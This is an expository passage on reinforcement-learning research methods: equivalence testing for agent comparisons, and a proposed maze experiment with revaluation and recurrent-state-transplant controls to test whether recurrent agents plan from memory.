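The experimenter first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the smallest difference that would matter, and then separately tests the hypothesis that the recurrent agent is worse by $\Delta$ or more and the hypothesis that it is better by $\Delta$ or more. If the experimenter can reject both at the 5% level, the agents are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

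In the example above, suppose the margin is 5 points. With five runs per agent, the 90% interval is about ±12, so the experiment can't establish equivalence even if the two averages are identical. With 30 runs per agent, the interval is ±4.3, and the experiment establishes equivalence only if the averages are within 0.7 points of each other. If the agents are equal, the experimenter needs about 70 runs of each for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence.

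The experimenter has to set the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could always choose one just wide enough for the agents to pass the test. The margin should also depend on how much memory could add. If a feedforward agent gains 20 points when it can see the hidden information, a margin of 5 is a quarter of the possible benefit. If it gains only 4, two agents could pass the test with that same margin even though one had recovered all the hidden information.

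### Two intervals from air hockey

*Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (Fan and Obst, 2026) illustrates how much two null results can differ. A simulated robot arm defends a goal in air hockey, and the puck disappears from its observations for up to half a second. In some pairs of shots, the observations are identical at the moment the puck disappears, but the puck is heading for opposite sides of the goal. An agent without memory must respond to both shots the same way at first.

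Fan and Obst compared a GRU with a simpler recurrent network whose memory update was purely linear, and trained each five times. When the puck disappeared for 400 milliseconds, the linear network saved 98.3% of shots and the GRU saved 97.8%. The 95% interval for the difference was −1.2 to 2.5 points. On the 45 shots that didn't belong to a pair, with the puck hidden for 500 milliseconds, the linear network saved 71.1% and the GRU saved 73.8%. The interval for that difference was −15.6 to 10.7 points.

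Neither difference is significant, but the first interval excludes any large difference under those conditions, while the second allows for a considerable advantage for either network. With a margin of 3 points set in advance, the first result would have passed an equivalence test. The second would have failed even with a margin of 10. Fan and Obst didn't set a margin, and they say their analysis wasn't designed to establish equivalence.

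Even the narrow interval applies only to the conditions Fan and Obst tested. Both networks had nearly perfect scores, which left little room for a difference. When Fan and Obst added small errors to the observed puck positions without retraining the networks, the linear network saved 98.5% of shots and the GRU saved 92.9%. The interval for this difference, 2.8 to 9.0 percentage points, excludes zero.

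Five runs were enough to show that memory helps. With the puck hidden for 400 milliseconds, a feedforward network saved 44.4% of shots, 54 percentage points fewer than the linear network, with an interval of 42 to 64 points. Having few runs is a problem mainly when the effect is small or when an experimenter wants to conclude that there is no effect.

These networks learned by imitating a teacher with an explicit world model, not from reward. The teacher supplied a correct action at every step, far more guidance than a reward at the end of a shot. The study shows what a small recurrent network can remember, but not whether it would learn to do so from reward. Imitation could also train a network poorly. One recurrent network trained only on the teacher's own games saved 67.1% of shots with the puck always visible. A network of the same design saved 98.7% after training that included situations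 reached by the student networks.

### A null result that is hard to interpret

Training problems and statistical uncertainty can occur together. In an undergraduate thesis, Graham (2024) compared DQN, PPO and a recurrent version of PPO with an LSTM. The agents chose between two sites, only one of which was active at a time. The active site could switch, and it didn't always give a reward. Graham varied the probabilities to create three levels of difficulty. (An Oxford repository entry attaches the thesis's abstract to *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022), a different and peer-reviewed article, apparently by mistake.)

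Memory should be useful in such a task. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the active site gives a reward half the time and there is a 10% chance that the active site changes after each attempt. After a reward, the agent should stay. If it then misses once, the chance that its site is active on the next attempt is still 75%, and after two misses in a row it is 58%. After three it falls to 43%, so the agent should switch sites. An agent that remembers only the last outcome can't tell the first miss from the third.

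Most of Graham's agents did no better than the accuracy expected from remembering just one step back. In the medium and difficult versions, DQN did best and recurrent PPO was close behind. These results alone don't show that recurrence fails to help or that it does slight harm.

But DQN and recurrent PPO differ in their learning algorithm as well as their memory, so their ranking doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Comparing PPO with recurrent PPO would isolate it better. If a longer memory could have raised the score, the recurrent agent's failure to beat the one-step standard suggests it hadn't learned to count misses, perhaps because of its settings or too little training. A narrow lead for DQN also means little unless the variation between runs is much smaller. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether recurrent agents can learn this task, and no evidence about whether they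 can plan.

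## What experiment could show that memory is used for planning?

Comparing scores can't establish that an agent plans with what it remembers, because an agent can earn the same reward from good habits without planning, and poor training can hide an ability to plan. A more direct experiment would intervene mid-episode by changing either the agent's memory or the maze it has memorised, then compare its next move with predictions made in advance. The design below combines methods that researchers have mostly used separately.

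### A maze that the agent sees once

In every episode the agent starts at a junction in a new maze. For one step it sees a picture of the whole maze, including the goal. The picture then disappears, the agent has to stand still for ten steps, and after that it sees only its own coordinates. Its weights stay fixed, so it can store the layout only in its recurrent state.

In this example, J is the junction, G is the goal, dots are floor and hash signs are walls. D is a wall that may open later, and A and B are floor squares the experimenter may move the goal to.

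```
.  .  B  .  .  G  .
.  #  D  #  #  #  .
A  .  J  .  .  .  .
```

The shortest way from J to G starts east and takes 7 moves, while going west takes 9. During the wait, the experimenter can briefly show the agent a new goal or an opened wall:

- If the goal moves to A, the agent should go west, which takes 2 moves.
- If the goal moves to B, which is due north but behind a wall, the agent should also go west, which takes 6 moves instead of 10.
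- If D opens and the goal stays at G, the agent should go north, which takes only 5 moves.

A real experiment would need larger mazes, because varying only the middle row would give $2^7 = 128$ layouts, few enough for an agent to memorise. Wijmans and colleagues trained a blind navigation agent in a single building with fixed coordinates, and it memorised the shortest paths. It succeeded every time in that building but never in a new one.

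The agent also has to understand the messages about changes, so some training episodes must include them. Training without changes would favour storing a route and forgetting the walls, because the agent would need only the route. The test should use new mazes and new combinations of walls and goals.

### What four kinds of agent would do

An agent with **no useful memory** can base its choice at the junction only on its coordinates, so it chooses in the same way in every maze.

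An agent with **remembered facts and fixed habits** remembers where the goal and walls are but follows a simple rule. For example, it might move toward the goal along the axis on which the goal is furthest away, and turn right if a wall blocks its path.

An agent with **remembered facts and planning** keeps the layout and uses it to work out a route when it needs one.

An agent with a **stored plan** remembers only a route and follows it. It may have planned the route while the picture was visible, but it doesn't remember the facts it would need to plan again.

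| Test | No useful memory | Facts and habits | Facts and planning | Stored plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | same choice in every maze | east | east | east |
| State reset during the wait | no effect | choice no longer fits the maze | choice no longer fits the maze | choice no longer fits the maze |
| State replaced by one from another maze | no effect | applies its rule to the other maze | takes the best route for the other maze | carries out the other maze's route |
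| Goal moves to A | no effect | west | west | east |
| Goal moves to B | no effect | east | west | east |
| Wall D opens | no effect | east | north | east |

Resetting the state distinguishes agents with useful memory from those without it, but doesn't distinguish among the other three hypotheses. Replacing the state with one from another maze is more informative, because the expected result is a particular wrong turn rather than general confusion. If the other maze has its goal at B, the agent with habits goes east, while the planner and the agent with a stored plan go west. No replacement of this kind can distinguish the planner from the agent with a stored plan, because a good stored plan is the same route that a planner would choose.

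Moving the goal to A identifies the stored plan but doesn't separate habits from planning, because both lead west. Moving it to B separates planning from habits and the stored plan, which both lead east, so the two moves together distinguish all three kinds of memory.

Opening D also separates planning from habits and stored plans, but an agent might have learned to walk towards any wall that opens. The experimenter should therefore include openings that don't help, such as opening D when the goal is at A, in which case a planner would still go west.

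The most revealing test would combine two of these changes. The experimenter replaces the agent's recurrent state with one from another maze and then announces a new goal. A planner should take the route to that goal that would be best in the other maze, even though that maze's walls aren't there. A stored route couldn't produce this behaviour, and the behaviour would show that the choice depended on the layout in the recurrent state, not just on the announced goal.

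The remaining alternative would be that the agent worked out a route to every possible goal while the picture was visible, and then looked up the right one. Preparing for opened walls as well is harder, because 20 possible goals and 15 walls give 300 combinations of a goal and a single opening.

### Changed rewards and changed routes

Psychologists have used similar tests on animals for almost a century. *The Successor Representation as a model of behavioural flexibility* (Ducarouge and Sigaud, 2017) describes a 1929 experiment in which Blodgett let rats explore a maze of six T-junctions. One group always found food at the end. The other two groups first found food there on the third or the seventh day, and improved only slowly before then. The day after the food appeared, their errors fell sharply. These rats had evidently learned about the maze before they had much reason to use that knowledge.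 Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

*Revaluation* tests change the value of a familiar outcome. In the version that Akam and colleagues describe as the traditional gold standard, an animal learns to press two levers for food pellets of two different flavours. The experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness, away from the levers. Finally, the animal chooses between the levers without receiving food, so that it can't learn the new values by trial and error during the test. An animal that predicts what each lever leads to should avoid the lever for the flavour paired with illness, while an animal that has learned only how rewarding each lever was should have no preference.

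*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes a version for people that tests two kinds of change separately. Participants learn two sequences of three images, each ending in a reward. They then see only the later parts again, with either the rewards or the final images swapped. Finally, they choose between the two starting images, which they haven't seen since the change. Swapping the rewards is like moving the goal in the maze, and swapping the images is like opening a wall.

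*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) explains why this distinction matters. An agent that stores only the total reward expected from each place fails both tests until it has retraced the affected routes. An agent with a successor representation can handle many changes of reward, but its table of expected visits depends on the old routes. If it learned the table while D was a wall, the table includes no routes through D, and changing the rewards doesn't add any.

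Opening a wall is therefore a harder test to pass without planning than moving the goal, but it isn't conclusive. Russek and colleagues also describe agents that can adapt to changed routes by revising such a table, either through further computation when they choose or by replaying old experiences between choices.

Latent learning is weaker evidence of planning for the same reason. Ducarouge and Sigaud found that a successor representation matched the behavior of Blodgett's rats better than either a model-free or a model-based learner did. The model-free learner gained nothing from unrewarded exploration, and the model-based learner improved more abruptly than the rats. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, found that the benefit of unrewarded exploration also depends on how the agent explored.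 Like rats, their simulated agents learned fastest if their earlier trials had ended where the reward would later appear. An agent could therefore fail a moved-goal test because of how it had explored. Showing the agent the whole maze in one picture avoids this problem.

Using a new maze in every episode also matters, because in a familiar maze a model-free learner could have a separate habit for each goal. *Model-based spatial navigation in the hippocampus-ventral striatum circuit* (2018) points out that such a learner could cope with several goals if its input included the current goal, though training would take much longer.

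Such habits don't seem to extend to goals that an agent has never pursued. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, trained agents in a fixed set of mazes, each with 20 objects. In each maze, 15 objects served as goals during training. The agents often walked past the other five but never had them as goals, and they were much worse at reaching them. They improved when a program selected relevant past episodes and put them into the agents' memory, but they were still far from perfect. The agents could therefore use information about a maze for a new purpose more easily when they had it in memory than when it had only shaped their weights.

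### Agents with models that fail to adapt

An agent can fail these tests even if it has a model of its world. Experiments have shown this in agents that certainly have one.

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, adapted the logic of revaluation into a measure called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two exits, T1 and T2, which at first pay 4 and 2. The agent trains until it has mastered this task. The reward at T1 then falls to 1, and for a while the agent trains only in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave. It experiences the lower reward but never revisits the rest of the environment. The researchers then test whether it heads for T2 from places in between.

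The best direction changes almost everywhere, even though the reward changes at only one exit. With the discount factor of 0.97 that they used in a small grid, T1 is at first the better choice unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T2, because

$$4 \times 0.97^{d} > 2 \quad \text{only if} \quad d < \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln 0.97} \approx 22.8$$

After the change, T2 is better unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T1.

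In the final phase the agent trains everywhere, and the LoCA regret measures how long it takes to adapt:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of test runs that reach T2 at the $i$-th test, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that already heads for T2 at the start of this phase has a regret of zero. These are the results for simple agents in the grid:

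| Agent | Learns a model | LoCA regret (training steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculates all values from its model | yes | 0 |
| Recalculates only the value of its current place | yes | 1,720 |
| Predicts two steps ahead | yes | 24,870 |
| Predicts five steps ahead | yes | 34,770 |
| Sarsa(λ), a model-free method | no | 14,920 |
| Q-learning | no | 39,520 |

Two of the agents with models did worse than Sarsa(λ). A prediction of where the agent will be in five steps depends on what the agent is assumed to do in between. The model that made such predictions learned them while the agent was heading for T1, so it kept predicting journeys to T1 after they had stopped being worthwhile.

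van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, an agent that learns a model and searches with it before each move. On a version of the Mountain Car task, in which a weak car has to climb a hill, its best regret was 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). It adapted much faster than the model-free method, but an ideal planner would have needed no further training at all.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2022) replaced the regret with a simpler classification. An agent is adaptive if it performs almost optimally both before the change and after training only near T1. An agent that never masters the original task isn't classified. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two well-known agents that learn models from images, both failed to adapt.

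The researchers found the reason by examining DreamerV2's predictions. When it retained its old experiences for training, they interfered with the new ones, and it kept overestimating the reward at T1. When the researchers cleared the old experiences, it learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. In a separate grid experiment, Sarsa(λ) earned more after the change than two agents with models. It kept walking to T1 for a reward of 1, while they mostly went back and forth and earned nothing. A higher score can therefore come from a habit that is no longer the best choice.

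Later work confirmed that agents can fail in this way even when they have a model. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) changed only which old experiences an agent discards. When a new experience arrives, the method deletes the oldest one from the same neighbourhood instead of the oldest overall. PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted much better with this change. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) gave agents separate models for different parts of the environment, so that the agents could revise one without damaging the others. This also helped them adapt. The paper added harder tests with noisy rewards and slippery ground.

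*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the LoCA results. An agent can learn a model and search with it but be unable to correct outdated predictions while keeping the valid ones. Failure on such a test is therefore evidence that the agent can't notice a change, revise its model and use the revised model to choose, but it doesn't show which step failed. Success doesn't identify the mechanism either, as van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge.

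LoCA also can't replace the maze experiment. It tests agents in new episodes, and an ordinary recurrent agent clears its state between episodes, so it would have to store the new information about T1 in its weights. In the maze, the agent gets the new information during the episode while its weights stay fixed, so only its recurrent state can store it.

### When changing goals defeat a recurrent agent

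*Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments* (Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues, 2020) introduced a game that comes close to the moved-goal test. The agent walks around a 4 by 4 grid of symbols and sees only the symbol at its own position and the symbol it has to find. Each time it finds that symbol, it gets a new goal in the same grid. The grid changes after 100 steps.

Earlier agents only matched a strategy that explores perfectly to find one goal and then forgets everything. A new agent, the Episodic Planning Network (EPN), soon took the shortest paths. It stores each step in a list and repeatedly compares all the entries with one another before choosing an action. It was trained with a model-free actor-critic method.

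In a larger task built from street photographs, an LSTM agent reached 10.0 goals per episode and the EPN reached 28.7. Agents that had a similar list of memories but lacked the repeated comparison reached at most 14.5, which suggests that most of the EPN's advantage came from the repeated comparison. The researchers could also decode the distance to the goal from the EPN's activity, and with each repetition of the comparison they could do so for locations farther from the goal.

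The LSTM's result is harder to interpret because the network may have remembered the streets but been unable to plan, or it may never have remembered them well enough. The maze experiment needs controls that distinguish these possibilities.

### Checking memory and planning separately

The recurrent agent should first pass a simple recall task. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) provides one in bsuite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks. As in the corridor, the agent has to remember one of two signals until the end of the episode. The paper's recurrent agent did well in episodes of up to 30 steps and was close to random in longer ones. Training sent errors back through exactly 30 steps, which would explain the cutoff. Two feedforward agents learned nothing in episodes longer than one step.

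In the example maze, the agent makes its last move about 17 steps after seeing the picture, so a network that fails the recall task at that length isn't ready for the experiment. Passing isn't enough, because a maze contains much more than one bit. Suppose 30 squares could each be wall or floor. If an agent recalls each one correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it recalls the whole layout correctly in only 4% of mazes. At 99% accuracy, it does so in 74%.

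A stricter check would show the same pictures, wait the same amount of time and then ask about a random square. The experimenter should train a separate copy of the network on these questions, because training the tested agent on them would teach it to remember walls that it might otherwise have ignored. Success would show that the network can learn to remember a layout. A probe could then check whether the tested agent remembers it.

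Another control gives the agent perfect memory by leaving the picture on the screen and updating it after every change. If this agent also goes the wrong way when the goal moves to B, poor memory can't be the reason. If it goes the right way and the ordinary agent doesn't, the ordinary agent has trouble storing the layout or using it from memory. Ritter and colleagues compared their agents with a program that knew the whole layout and always took the shortest path. This comparison gives the best possible score, but it can't show whether a particular network could have learned to plan, so the agent with perfect memory should have the same network and training as the ordinary one.

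A comparison agent should also have the same amount of computation as the ordinary agent. If the ordinary agent updates its state once per step and waits ten steps after a message, a comparison agent that sees the maze but starts every step from a blank state should make ten updates before it moves. Otherwise, the ordinary agent might win because it had more time to calculate, rather than because it carried useful information forward. Varying the wait after the message would give further evidence, because a planner might choose better with more time, but an agent following a stored route would not.

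### Replacing the state without breaking the network

The simplest way to erase an agent's memory is to set its recurrent state to zero, but the results can mislead. The state is normally zero only at the start of an episode, just before the network receives the picture. A zero state ten steps later, with no picture, never occurs in training, so the agent might act strangely even if it had stored nothing useful. In the Sokoban interventions described earlier, random changes to the recurrent state sometimes redirected the agent too.

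A better replacement is a state that the same network reached on its own in another episode, at the same junction and equally long after seeing the picture. The experimenter can choose that episode at random to erase the memory of the current maze, or test a specific prediction by choosing an episode whose maze calls for a different turn. They should also try states from mazes that differ from the current one only in a wall far from any useful route. If the agent still gets lost, the replacement itself is disrupting the agent.

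Moving memory states between episodes of a single agent, with no further training, would directly test how the agent uses its own memory. The transplants by Wijmans and colleagues couldn't show this, because a second agent, trained to use such memories, navigated instead of the first.

A reset also measures only how much a trained agent relies on its memory. An agent trained without old information might have learned to manage without it, so Wijmans and colleagues trained agents that could use only a limited number of recent steps. Even with 256 steps, the most they could train with, these agents did worse than agents with unlimited memory, so the older information was useful for the task.

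If an agent passes these checks, takes the correct turn after both kinds of change, and follows the walls of a transplanted maze to a new goal, planning from memory would be the best explanation, especially if the agent also succeeds in mazes larger than those it trained on. Researchers could test this further by looking in the recurrent state for routes that change after the message but before the agent moves. If the agent instead keeps taking the old route, even though it recalls the layout and its counterpart with perfect memory adapts, that would be good evidence that its training didn't teach it to plan from memory. This conclusion would require enough training runs for an equivalence test to rule out a useful amount of adaptation.
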